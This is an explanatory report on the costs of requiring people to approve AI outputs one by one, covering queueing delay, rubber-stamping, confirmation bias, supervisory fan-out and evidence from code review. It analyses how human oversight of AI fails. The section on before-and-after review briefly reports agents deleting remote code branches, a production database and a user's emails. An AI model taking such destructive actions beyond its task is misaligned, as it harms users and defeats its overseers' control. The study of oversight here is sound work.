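# Costs of synchronous human oversight: delay, rubber-stamping and confirmation bias when people must approve AI outputs one by one

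## What an approval gate does and how its costs are counted

An approval gate is a point in a workflow that holds an AI system's output, or an action the system proposes, until a reviewer approves or rejects it. Gates are used for the commands that coding agents run, the code that AI systems write for shared projects and the figures they extract from documents. They are the most literal way of keeping a "human in the loop". They appeal to people because AI systems make mistakes, and a reviewer who checks each output before it takes effect has a chance to stop the bad ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the European Union's AI Act treats human oversight, the broader idea behind these gates, as a primary safeguard for high-risk systems.

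Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present one programmer with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The programmer reads no faster than before. The resulting problems are partly psychological and partly arithmetical, and explaining the arithmetic requires a few terms.

### One output at the gate

An AI agent works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around such agents, describes how the software handles a review. It pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. The pause lasts as long as the reviewer takes to turn up and read the context.

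*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, has the agent pause and ask a person when its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. Sending an output to a human reviewer instead of letting it pass automatically is called escalation. In the extreme case, a gate escalates every output unconditionally.

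Claude Code provides a simple example of an approval gate. A programmer asks for a bug fix, and the model proposes to run the project's tests. In manual mode, the program stops, displays the command ("npm test") with a short description, and asks whether to proceed. According to Anthropic's documentation, "Yes" runs the command. "No" with a comment sends the comment to the model as the reason for the refusal, and the model continues, taking it into account. A bare "No" in the main conversation ends the model's turn. Another option approves the command and saves a rule that removes the gate for later commands of the same form in that project.

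A pull request is a much larger unit. It is a proposed change to a shared body of code, and it takes effect when somebody merges it. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, reviewers can comment, approve or request changes, and administrators can require approval before merging, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. If Copilot, GitHub's own AI system, wrote the change, any required approval must come from someone other than the person who asked for it, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*. The gate therefore takes up a second person's time.

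That second reviewer no longer has to be human. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a setting, off by default, that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number of approvals. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that approves or blocks outputs in a person's place.

The last case is a clerical task from *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. On each screen, participants saw a table and a value "according to the AI", and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had in fact prepared the values by hand and planted errors of the kinds that language models make, so they knew which values were wrong. People who run an approval gate in daily use seldom know this.

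### Before the effect or after it

In synchronous review, the AI system waits and its output takes no effect until a person decides. In asynchronous review, the output takes effect first, and a person later corrects or reverses it if it proves wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes an "async approval" in which the agent pauses, emails someone and resumes once that person agrees. This is still synchronous review, even if the reviewer is away from the screen and slow to reply, because the output has no effect until they agree.

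*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) instead follows a taxonomy in which "synchronous" oversight means watching a system in real time with the power to step in. This kind of monitoring is not an approval gate, because the system keeps running while the overseer watches.

Their own study is a good example of asynchronous review. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. Students didn't have to wait for a tutor, but by the time a tutor found a bad answer, a student had already read it.

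That may be tolerable for a muddled statistics explanation, but other actions can't be corrected afterward. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's internal log: an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server, and another attempted to restructure a live database. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a live production database and another that deleted its user's emails. An audit the next morning can establish what happened and perhaps prevent a repeat, but it can't unsend a message or recall leaked data. The one advantage a synchronous gate has over a later audit is that it can stop such actions before they happen, which is why Mitchell and colleagues argue that people must assess an agent's actions during execution.

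Holding an output for approval matters more when the output is hard to undo, so a gate adds little when changes are easy to reverse. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, lets the agent edit files inside the project without a prior check because version control (software that keeps earlier versions) makes those edits reviewable later.

It also depends on the reviewer noticing that something is wrong. Faas and colleagues argue that a gate provides no oversight at all when people approve outputs as a matter of routine.

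### Four outcomes and the rates they yield

An output is either good or bad (wrong or harmful), and the reviewer either approves or rejects it. That leaves four possible outcomes.

| | Good output | Wrong or harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Sound work goes ahead | Escaped error |
| **Reviewer rejects** | False rejection | Caught error |

All the basic measures come from counting these cells. The error rate is the share of the AI system's outputs that are wrong or harmful before review, so it does not depend on the reviewer. The catch rate is the share of those bad outputs that the reviewer stops. An escaped error is a bad output that the reviewer approves. The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer approves.

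False rejections are easy to overlook because they cause no visible failure, but they can be common. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, one table contained a correct value that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Only 21 percent of the checkers accepted it, and at a real approval gate the rest would have sent back correct work.

Catch rates depend on the kind of error, so a single overall figure would hide the differences. The same checkers caught 82 percent of mistyped or invented numbers and about 77 percent of values taken from the wrong year or category, but 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

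Nor is a high catch rate enough by itself, because anyone can reach 100 percent by rejecting everything. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, handles this with signal detection theory, a standard method for separating the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. It takes the hit rate H (here the catch rate) and the false-alarm rate FA (the share of good outputs rejected) and computes a sensitivity:

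d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who rejects outputs at random has equal rates of hits and false alarms, so their d′ is zero however many errors they stop. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and rejects 10 percent of good outputs has a d′ of about 2.1, and so does one who catches 90 percent and rejects 20 percent. The second reviewer catches more errors only because they are more willing to reject outputs. When errors are rare, this extra willingness mostly affects good work. Among 1,000 outputs of which 20 are bad, the second reviewer stops two more errors than the first and rejects 98 more good outputs.

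### Why a high approval rate is ambiguous

The approval rate is the easiest of these numbers to collect, because it requires only a log of the gate's decisions. Measuring the catch rate also requires knowing which outputs were bad. A very high approval rate does not prove either that nobody is checking or that the AI system is excellent.

Write E for the error rate, C for the catch rate and F for the share of good outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

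approval rate = (1 − E)(1 − F) + E(1 − C)

If the reviewer never rejects good work, F is zero and the expression simplifies to 1 − E × C. With an error rate of 2 percent, a reviewer who catches every error has an approval rate only two percentage points lower than one who catches none. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 outputs, 20 of them bad.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Catch rate | Escaped errors |
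|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing, approves everything | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| Catches half the errors, rejects nothing else | 99% | 50% | 10 |
| Catches every error, rejects nothing else | 98% | 100% | 0 |
| Reads nothing, rejects 50 outputs at random | 95% | about 5% | about 19 |

The random rejecter in the last row has the lowest approval rate of the four reviewers, so a manager who took rejections as a sign of diligence would rank this reviewer above the perfect checker.

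Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It takes this to suggest that many users click through by reflex, but grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful review could also produce a high approval rate. If one command in 200 were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.5 percent. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, and reads this as closer scrutiny. That may be right, but plans may also deserve rejection more often, since a safe plan might still not be what the user wanted.

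Measuring the catch rate requires knowing where the errors are, so the usual method is to place known errors, called seeded errors, among real outputs and see whether the reviewer stops them. Anthropic commissioned a study that used this method. An outside firm ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. At that rate, a reviewer of the 1,000 outputs above would stop about three of the 20 bad ones and approve 99.7 percent of the total.

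The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. Anthropic also published the result while promoting an automated replacement for the prompts. Even so, the result is evidence about how closely people scrutinize what they approve, which the 97 percent figure cannot provide.

Review time is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, because a short review can be competent, for example when the command is "npm test" and the reviewer has seen it before. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays constant, since the reviewer may have stopped reading. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations track the time spent on each decision, the age of the queue and whether reviewers detect seeded errors.

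### Three costs that feed one another

The first cost of synchronous review is delay, because finished work waits in a queue until a person gets to it. The second is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining them closely enough to notice an error. The third is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and give more weight to evidence for an answer one already holds or has been shown. It can affect approval decisions because the reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming a view. Confirmation bias differs from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, because a reviewer can check diligently but look only for evidence that the answer is right.

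Delay and cursory checking both depend on utilisation, the share of a reviewer's time that arriving reviews take up. Participants in *Bias in the Loop* spent an average of 48 seconds on each table after the first three. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 outputs a day would take more than 13 hours, or 167 percent utilisation for a reviewer with an eight-hour day, and the backlog would grow every day. Without more reviewers or fewer outputs, the reviewer could keep up only by cutting each check to under 29 seconds.

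Beck and colleagues found that people who spent more time on the task missed fewer errors, after adjusting for differences such as age and attitude to AI. These people also rejected more correct values, and the simple correlation between time and overall accuracy was close to zero. The study did not assign people to work fast or slowly, so the link may partly reflect differences between careful workers and others. It is still consistent with the expectation that pressure to clear the queue shortens checks and lets more errors through. Haste probably also worsens the bias, since earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people rely more on an AI's suggestions when they have little time to decide. Anthropic acknowledges that repeated prompts tire users.

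Catching more errors also lengthens the reviewer's queue, because a rejected output usually comes back in another form. The agent tries another route or the author revises the code, and the new version must pass the same gate.

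## Why waiting for a reviewer slows a fast system

Even a reviewer with enough time to check every output can keep most of them waiting, because outputs arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to check than others. If three arrive together, two have to wait, even if the reviewer had nothing to do for the previous half hour. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that studies waiting lines, gives a way to calculate the delay.

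### One reviewer

The arrival rate λ is the average number of outputs that reach the gate in an hour. The service rate μ is the number the reviewer could get through in an hour of uninterrupted work. Dividing the first by the second gives the utilisation, ρ = λ/μ. The simplest model assumes that outputs arrive at random, independently of one another, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The mean wait before a review begins is then

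wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

A new output has, on average, ρ/(1 − ρ) outputs ahead of it, including the one under review. Each takes an average of 1/μ hours to review, so the average wait is the product of the two, ρ/(μ − λ) hours.

A reviewer who needs an average of five minutes per output can handle 12 an hour. If 6 outputs arrive an hour, a new one has, on average, one other ahead of it and waits five minutes. At 10.8 an hour, it has nine ahead of it and waits 45 minutes. The last column of the table gives the results for a team of five with the same arrival rates per person.

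| Arrivals per reviewer per hour | Utilisation | Mean wait, one reviewer | Mean wait, five reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min | 0.3 min |
| 9 | 75% | 15 min | 1.8 min |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 min | 7.6 min |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 min | 17.6 min |
| 12 or more | 100% or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

When arrivals rise by a fifth, from 9 to 10.8 an hour, the wait for a single reviewer triples. Above 12 arrivals an hour, the reviewer falls further behind every hour. At 15, an eight-hour day ends with about 24 outputs still waiting, which is two more hours of work.

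The waits in the table are long-run averages. If a reviewer starts each morning with an empty queue, waits at 95 percent utilisation will usually be shorter than the table shows, because a queue so close to capacity takes many working days to reach its long-run average.

When a reviewer is near capacity, small changes in reviewing speed greatly change the wait. If 10.8 outputs arrive each hour, a reviewer who slows from 5 minutes per output to 5.25 doubles the mean wait from 45 minutes to 90. Rejections also lengthen the wait. Suppose nine new outputs arrive each hour and a fifth of all reviews end in rejection, after which the output is revised and resubmitted. The reviewer then receives 11.25 outputs an hour, and the mean wait before each review rises from 15 minutes to 75.

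The spread of review times matters too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that holds for any distribution of review times:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their mean. Exponentially distributed review times have a c² of 1, which gives the simple formula. If every review took exactly five minutes, c² would be zero and waits for the single reviewer would halve. But if 19 reviews in 20 took two minutes and the twentieth took 62, the mean would still be five minutes and the waits would be almost four times as long as in the table. Bursts of arrivals, such as a rush before a deadline, lengthen the queue further.

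### Several reviewers

When c reviewers share one queue, an output waits only if all of them are busy, and the first to finish takes it. The mean wait becomes

wait = P / (cμ − λ)

where P is the probability that a new output finds everyone busy. The Erlang-C formula supplies P. Write a for λ/μ, the average number of reviewers that the work would occupy, and ρ for a/c. Then

P = A / (A + the sum of aᵏ/k! for k from 0 to c − 1), with A = (aᶜ/c!) / (1 − ρ)

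Sharing helps a lot, as the table's last column indicates, but waits still rise steeply near full utilisation. With five reviewers, outputs wait more than twice as long at 95 percent utilisation as at 90 percent. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) plots the probability of waiting with teams of 6, 10 and 15 doctors and finds the same sharp rise at each size.

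The gain from pooling reviewers depends on any reviewer being able to take any output. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), a model of tasks that an AI system hands over to people, assumes a pool of interchangeable experts. Bartolucci and Vivo caution that the real constraint is often a smaller group, such as a few senior reviewers or specialists. If five programmers each understand a different part of a codebase, each has a separate queue, and outputs wait as long as they would for a single reviewer.

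### When the wait outlasts the action

The acceptable wait for a reviewer depends on the action. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a framework for turning legal obligations into checks that run while an AI agent works. Under its timing test for human review, every rule that sends an action to a person must state a "reversibility window", the time in which somebody can still undo the action without the cost growing. If the expected wait exceeds the window, the escalation is too slow to serve as oversight.

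When a reviewer must approve an action before the system takes it, there is nothing to undo yet, so the approval only has to come while the action is still worth taking. Approving a repair to a failing website does little good after the customers have left, and a supplier's quote may expire before the reviewer approves the purchase.

If a gate fails the test, Besanson proposes adding reviewers, changing the rule for what gets escalated, or blocking that class of action outright. If no reviewer reaches an action in time, the system must deny it, because approving by default would turn the gate off when the queue is longest. Denying by default is safer, but it rejects good actions along with bad ones without anyone having reviewed them.

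One of Besanson's worked examples is a purchasing agent whose orders of €50,000 or more wait up to 600 seconds for a manager and then lapse. If the manager is the five-minute reviewer from the table, the mean wait reaches ten minutes at eight orders an hour, so the gate passes a test based on the average up to that rate. Yet in the simple queueing model, about a third of orders at that rate would still be waiting for review to begin after ten minutes, and about half would have no decision. For 95 percent of reviews to begin in time, the manager would have to receive fewer than three orders an hour and be free more than three-quarters of the time. These figures slightly overstate the problem because lapsed orders leave the queue and shorten it for the rest. A test based on the share of actions that get a decision in time would therefore be stricter than one based on the average wait.

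### Agents that stop while they wait

A review backlog can grow without limit only if agents keep submitting work while earlier requests wait. A coding agent does this when it opens a pull request and moves on to its next task. An agent that stops at a permission prompt submits nothing more until someone answers, so six such agents can never have more than six requests waiting, however slow the reviewer is.

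The delay then takes the form of idle agents. Suppose each agent runs for 15 minutes on average before it needs an approval, and each approval takes five minutes of the reviewer's time, with both varying at random as before. The standard queueing model for a group of machines that share one repairer gives these results:

| Agents | Reviewer busy | Approvals per hour | Agents running, on average | Mean wait before review |
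|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.0 | 0.8 | none |
| 2 | 47% | 5.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 min |
| 4 | 79% | 9.5 | 2.4 | 5.2 min |
| 6 | 95% | 11.4 | 2.8 | 11.7 min |
| 8 | 99% | 11.9 | 3.0 | 20.3 min |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 12.0 | 3.0 | 40 min |

Six agents keep the reviewer just as busy as 11.4 requests an hour arriving independently. The mean wait is under 12 minutes instead of 95, because at most five requests can be in line behind the one under review. But on average more than half of the agents are idle. Going from eight agents to twelve barely increases the work done and doubles the wait. The average number of agents running does not rise above three, however many the owner adds.

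### How many agents one person can supervise

Engineers who study the remote control of robots and drones met this limit well before AI agents existed. Their name for the number of machines one person can supervise is fan-out. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, set out the derivation. A machine runs unattended for a "neglect time" before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The operator then spends an "interaction time" putting it right. During one machine's neglect time the operator can attend to others, so

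fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each machine runs for 15 minutes and needs five minutes of attention, an operator can attend to three others while one runs, for a total of four machines.

The formula gives an upper limit because, as Nehme and Cummings point out, it assumes that requests come one at a time and get an instant response, and that the operator never sits idle while a machine needs help. Perfect timing would keep three of the four agents running at every moment, but with the random timing in the table above, only 2.4 run on average.

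Agents that can work alone for longer let one person supervise many more of them only if the reviews stay short. An agent that runs for an hour instead of 15 minutes may produce four times as much to check, and if the review then takes 20 minutes instead of five, fan-out is still four.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula and measured it. Their version is

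fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With the same 15 minutes of neglect time and five minutes of interaction time, an average wait of five minutes cuts fan-out from 4 to 2.5. Waiting time here covers the time the operator spends dealing with another vehicle first and the time before the operator notices that a vehicle needs help. A vehicle also waits while the operator works out what to do, but the formula counts that as part of the interaction time.

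Twelve people, most of them with military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. The researchers tracked mouse clicks and screen events in half-hour sessions, one with seven changes of plan and one with thirteen. On average, drones waited 81.5 seconds while the operator solved a problem, 35 seconds in a queue, and 263.7 seconds when the operator had not noticed the problem. In the busier sessions, waits caused by unnoticed problems made up 72 percent of all waiting time.

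Including the waits lowered predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on the software the operators used. Cummings and Mitchell's 36 percent figure is the most relevant to approval gates. It came from the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, a scheme known as management by exception. Operators still had to change routes when plans changed, and still failed to notice some of the drones that needed their attention.

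One version of the software flagged busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became fixated on perfecting the schedule, and in the busier sessions they left drones waiting longer than users of the fully automated version did. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions are uncertain. The 81.5 seconds also includes the time operators took to reorient themselves when they switched drones, which the study could not measure separately.

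*Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) reports a larger experiment, with 74 participants, in which busier operators left vehicles waiting longer through inattention. Standard queueing formulas omit this delay because they assume that a free reviewer starts on the next item at once, so they probably underestimate waits when reviewers are busy nearly all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which performance fell markedly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time, which is one argument for rules that cap a reviewer's load.

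Programmers who run several coding agents at once have similar lapses. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users, eight of whom said they usually ran three sessions at a time. Some periodically discovered that an agent had been waiting on an unanswered question, which one described as "wasting my agent's time".

The researchers then built a dashboard that flags agents in need of attention, along with a planning tool and a log of each session. In a test with 16 developers, the average peak number of simultaneous agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63 percent more tasks per minute. Their sense of control did not improve significantly. The test shows that better alerts can recover time lost to unnoticed requests, but it left out reviewing and merging code, so it does not measure the time a careful review needs.

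### The ceiling on total speed

Even with no queue at all, review limits how much a faster model can help. Suppose AI speeds up a fraction f of the original task time by a factor k, and the rest takes as long as before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Under what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, if a step takes up a fraction f of a process's total time, making that step k times faster cannot speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f), however large k becomes. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example in which generating a candidate design takes 20 percent of the time. Making that step 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.235, and making it instantaneous would give only 1.25.

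*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses data from *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, to estimate the maximum speedup when an expert reviews every output. An expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and an expert needed 109 minutes to assess one. If every draft were good enough to use, the work would go 3.56 times as fast (404/113.5). Even an instant draft would raise that only to about 3.7. OpenAI announced that models could do such tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure included only the model's own time.

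Failed drafts lower the speed-up further, because the GDPval calculation adds the expert's full working time for each draft that needs redoing. GPT-5's drafts beat the expert's own work 39 percent of the time, and if the expert redoes the other 61 percent from scratch, the speed-up is only 1.12. Better models than GPT-5 have since appeared, and better drafts move the speed-up towards the ceiling, but the ceiling hardly moves unless review gets faster. Lijo's 109 minutes is a grading time, though, and a reviewer at work might need less or more.

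A review queue can eliminate the time saved. If the draft waits 290 minutes for review, the task takes as long in total as it would if an expert started at once and did it by hand.

If a person reviews every output, the same limit applies when people use AI to do more tasks in the same time instead of doing each one faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to human effort in AI-assisted work, discusses this use of AI for routine problems. A reviewer who spends 109 minutes on each GDPval task can finish about 4.4 in an eight-hour day, compared with about 1.2 by hand, so the ratio is again 3.7.

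*Between Spark and Silicon* notes that overlapping generation and review can help, because a reviewer can check finished parts while the AI system is still working on the rest. But if the output would have to wait for a mandatory review anyway, generating it sooner doesn't finish the work any earlier.

### When faster tasks mean longer waits

Speeding up the average task can lengthen the queue if task times also become more variable. Bartolucci and Vivo compare a team that does tasks by hand with a team that reviews AI drafts. By hand, a task takes an hour on average, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, each draft takes half an hour to review, but 15 percent of drafts contain an error that the reviewer misses and that later adds more than two hours of work on average. The mean time per task falls to 51 minutes, but c² rises to 1.25.

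In Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, the wider spread of task times with AI can outweigh the lower mean, because a few long repairs hold up everything behind them. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, tasks wait 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI, even though the typical task is quicker with AI. They call this effect the "variance wedge". In this example it disappears above about 0.76 arrivals an hour, because the manual team is then so near its limit that any reduction in the average workload matters more than the spread.

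A longer wait does not necessarily delay completion, because the task itself takes less time. In the example, the total from arrival to completion is about 93 minutes either way, because the extra waiting cancels the time saved on the task. If rework times had a heavier tail, with a c² of 2.25, the AI route would take 112 minutes in total.

These results are theoretical, and the numbers are illustrative. The model also assumes that longer reviews do not make the remaining errors less serious. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that careful reviewers may catch the worst errors first, which would shorten the long repairs and weaken the effect.

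AI can still help a team keep up when it has more work than it can do, provided that review and expected rework together take less human time than doing the task by hand. A team that receives 1.1 one-hour tasks for every hour it has available will keep falling further behind. With the same 0.85-hour average for AI-assisted tasks, it would have to use AI for at least 61 percent of them to stabilize its queue. A manager who measures only review time may overestimate this benefit, since errors that customers or other departments have to fix never appear in the team's figures.

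Congestion also changes how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer glances at a draft and judges that it has a probability π of containing an error. Let K be the cost of an escaped error, κ the rate at which review reduces the remaining risk, and θ the cost that an hour of reviewing imposes by delaying everything else in the queue. Starting a review reduces expected losses at a rate of κKπ and costs θ, so in Bartolucci and Vivo's model it pays only when

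π > θ / (κK)

As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold for review. In one example, riskier drafts become more common while the arrival rate stays the same. Drafts then take more time to review or repair, and the added congestion raises the threshold from about 11 percent to 33 percent. A draft with a 30 percent chance of error would be reviewed in the calmer setting but not in the busier one. For a draft with a 50 percent chance of error, the best review time falls from about 46 minutes to 13. The reviewer in this model checks less because delay has become more harmful, not because of fatigue or bias.

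At an approval gate, drafts below the threshold still need a decision, so the reviewer approves them unread. These approvals take almost no time, which keeps the queue short. Short waits may therefore mean that the gate has enough reviewers or that its reviewers have stopped checking much of what they approve.

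## What software teams show about review delay

Researchers can use pull requests to test the queueing models against real approval gates. GitHub records when an author submits a change, when a reviewer responds, what the reviewer writes and when someone merges the change. Researchers have used these records to measure how review changed as coding agents began to write much of the code. The records are also relevant to rubber-stamping because they contain some evidence of how much reviewers did before approving.

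### Longer waits at 655 firms

Jellyfish sells software that tracks the work of engineering teams. It combines GitHub activity with calendars, personnel records, logs of AI use and data from Jira, where teams list planned features and fixes and mark each one as resolved when they finish it. Chen and Stratton (2026) used these data in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* to estimate how AI coding tools change a firm's output. The November version covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, as Woodruff reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

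The firms adopted the tools at different times, which allows a "staggered difference-in-differences" comparison. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in March and another waits until September. If time to approval rises over the summer by 30 percent at the first firm and 10 percent at the second, the estimated effect of the agents is the difference, 20 percentage points. Chen and Stratton pool many such comparisons.

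The method assumes that, without agents, early adopters would have followed the same trend as late adopters and firms that never adopted. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend heavily on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which probably has little to do with how fast it is growing. That is plausible, but the dates were not random. A firm that bought agents just as it started a difficult new product would see longer reviews because of both the agents and the product.

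| Measure | Change after a firm adopted coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Active review time | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | +13.7% |

Code waited longer for a reviewer to start, and the review itself also took longer. Time to approval rose slightly less than either the wait or the active review. That could not happen if the two made up the whole delay and all three figures described the same pull requests, so the estimates probably come from slightly different samples or calculations.

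The figure for resolved issues is less certain. In the August version, with data up to March 2026, Chen and Stratton found that agents increased pull requests by 23 percent but had no significant effect on resolved issues, and they ruled out a rise in resolved issues of more than 12 percent. Their November estimate is above that limit, though they describe it as borderline. Agents may have improved in the extra five months, and the sample of firms also changed. But both versions report longer reviews, more comments and a bottleneck at code review.

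### Reviewers who slowed down

These results are strong evidence against a general claim that reviewers rubber-stamp AI code when they receive a large volume of it. Reviewers at these firms took longer and wrote more, and authors had to revise a larger share of their changes. If reviewers had stopped reading, they would have finished sooner and written less. Chen and Stratton also estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7 percent while labour spent on review rose by 43.4 percent. Woodruff had argued in an essay earlier the same week that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp when output triples, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

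Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, and the estimate was slightly negative. To keep bugs level as pull requests increased, reviewers would have had to catch a larger share of errors, unless the error rate fell. Suppose a team used to receive 100 pull requests a month, ten of them with a serious error, and its reviewers caught eight. With 136 pull requests and the same error rate, nearly 14 would contain a serious error, and reviewers would have to catch about 85 percent of them, up from 80, to let only two through. If the agents' code was worse than what people used to write, as Chen and Stratton's model implies, the catch rate would have to rise further.

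Only part of the extra review time was extra attention. There were 35.7 percent more pull requests and each took 58.5 percent longer, so review labour would have risen 115 percent if every hour of active review were an hour of work. The estimated increase was 43.4 percent. The measured time probably included periods when authors were making revisions and reviewers were doing other things. Review labour rose by only about 6 percent per pull request, and each pull request contained about 6 percent more code. Dividing one average by another is rough, but the result suggests that reviewers kept up their usual effort per line rather than reading much more carefully.

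Firms could not easily reduce the delay by hiring. Someone already familiar with the code did 82.8 percent of the reviews, so a new engineer adds little review capacity at first. Woodruff reports that 79.1 percent of the firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting.

These findings may not apply to every team. Woodruff notes that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The bug measure counts only faults that someone noticed and reported in Jira, so it misses undiscovered security holes, and the paper has no data on production outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed, an engineer, described outages caused by AI-generated commits, after which the company required senior approval for any AI-generated code. An average over 655 firms can also hide some where review collapsed.

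Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years gives managers a reason to push for faster review. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8 percent by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4 percent. Woodruff worries that firms will pursue the larger increase by setting targets for time to merge, which teams could meet by checking less.

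### From commits to releases

Individual developers show an even larger gap between code written and software finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared how the two developers' activity changed from that week on. Developers from the same year would have made a poor comparison group because many were using AI privately.

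Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by about 40 percent with autocomplete, the first of three generations of tools. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the cumulative gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that take a task and work alone brought it to 180 percent. Yet releases, the packaged versions that users install, rose by only 30 percent. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to coding tools without AI and found no sign that adopters had already been pulling ahead of their matches.

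Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, as the percentage change in the mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory, while at very high values producers can swap one for the other almost freely. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for AI output and human effort, so if human effort became 10 percent more expensive relative to AI output, producers would shift the mix by only about 2.5 percent.

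A low elasticity also limits what more AI output can achieve. Let A stand for AI output and H for human effort, and set both to 1 at the start. If the two have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling A while H stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying A by ten raises output by just under 26 percent, and no increase in A can raise it by more than 26 percent. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights produce a ceiling. Amdahl's law sets a similar limit on how much a process can be sped up.

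Review is one of the human inputs that could hold releases back, but the gap between 180 and 30 percent overstates its part, because some of the gap comes from how the numbers were calculated. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, a summary of the research from the MIT Sloan School of Management, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. The 180 percent figure still includes the commits those agents add. Without them, the comparison is between 140 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases.

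Much of the loss also happens before a reviewer sees anything. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before, but only 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests. Review can explain only part of the remaining drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases, because testing, polishing and deciding what users want also happen between those two steps. One release can also bundle any number of changes, so a team that doubled its work but kept a monthly schedule would show no gain in releases.

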